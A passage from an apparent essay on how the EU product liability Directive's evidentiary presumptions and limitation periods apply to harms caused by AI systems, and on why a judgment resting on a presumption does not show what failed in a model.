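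That drawback may be acceptable. The vendor is usually the only party that can produce the evidence, and a penalty for failing to produce it gives the vendor a reason to do so. If most vendors respond by producing their evidence, courts will decide more cases on evidence rather than presumptions.

Engineers and safety researchers shouldn't treat a judgment based on a presumption as a discovery about the system. If a court presumes a defect because the vendor withheld its test results, nobody has learned which part of the model failed or what change would have prevented the harm. A judgment based on those results may show both. Anyone who cites a court's decision as evidence that an AI system's harm was avoidable should check whether it rests on a presumption or on evidence about the system.

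The Directive's presumptions also leave open whether the harm was unnecessary. They cover the defect and its link to the damage, but not whether a safer version would have sacrificed something more important. A vendor may have to pay for a death even if its system saved more lives than any alternative then available. It may also owe nothing for a death it could easily have prevented, if the family claims too late. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.
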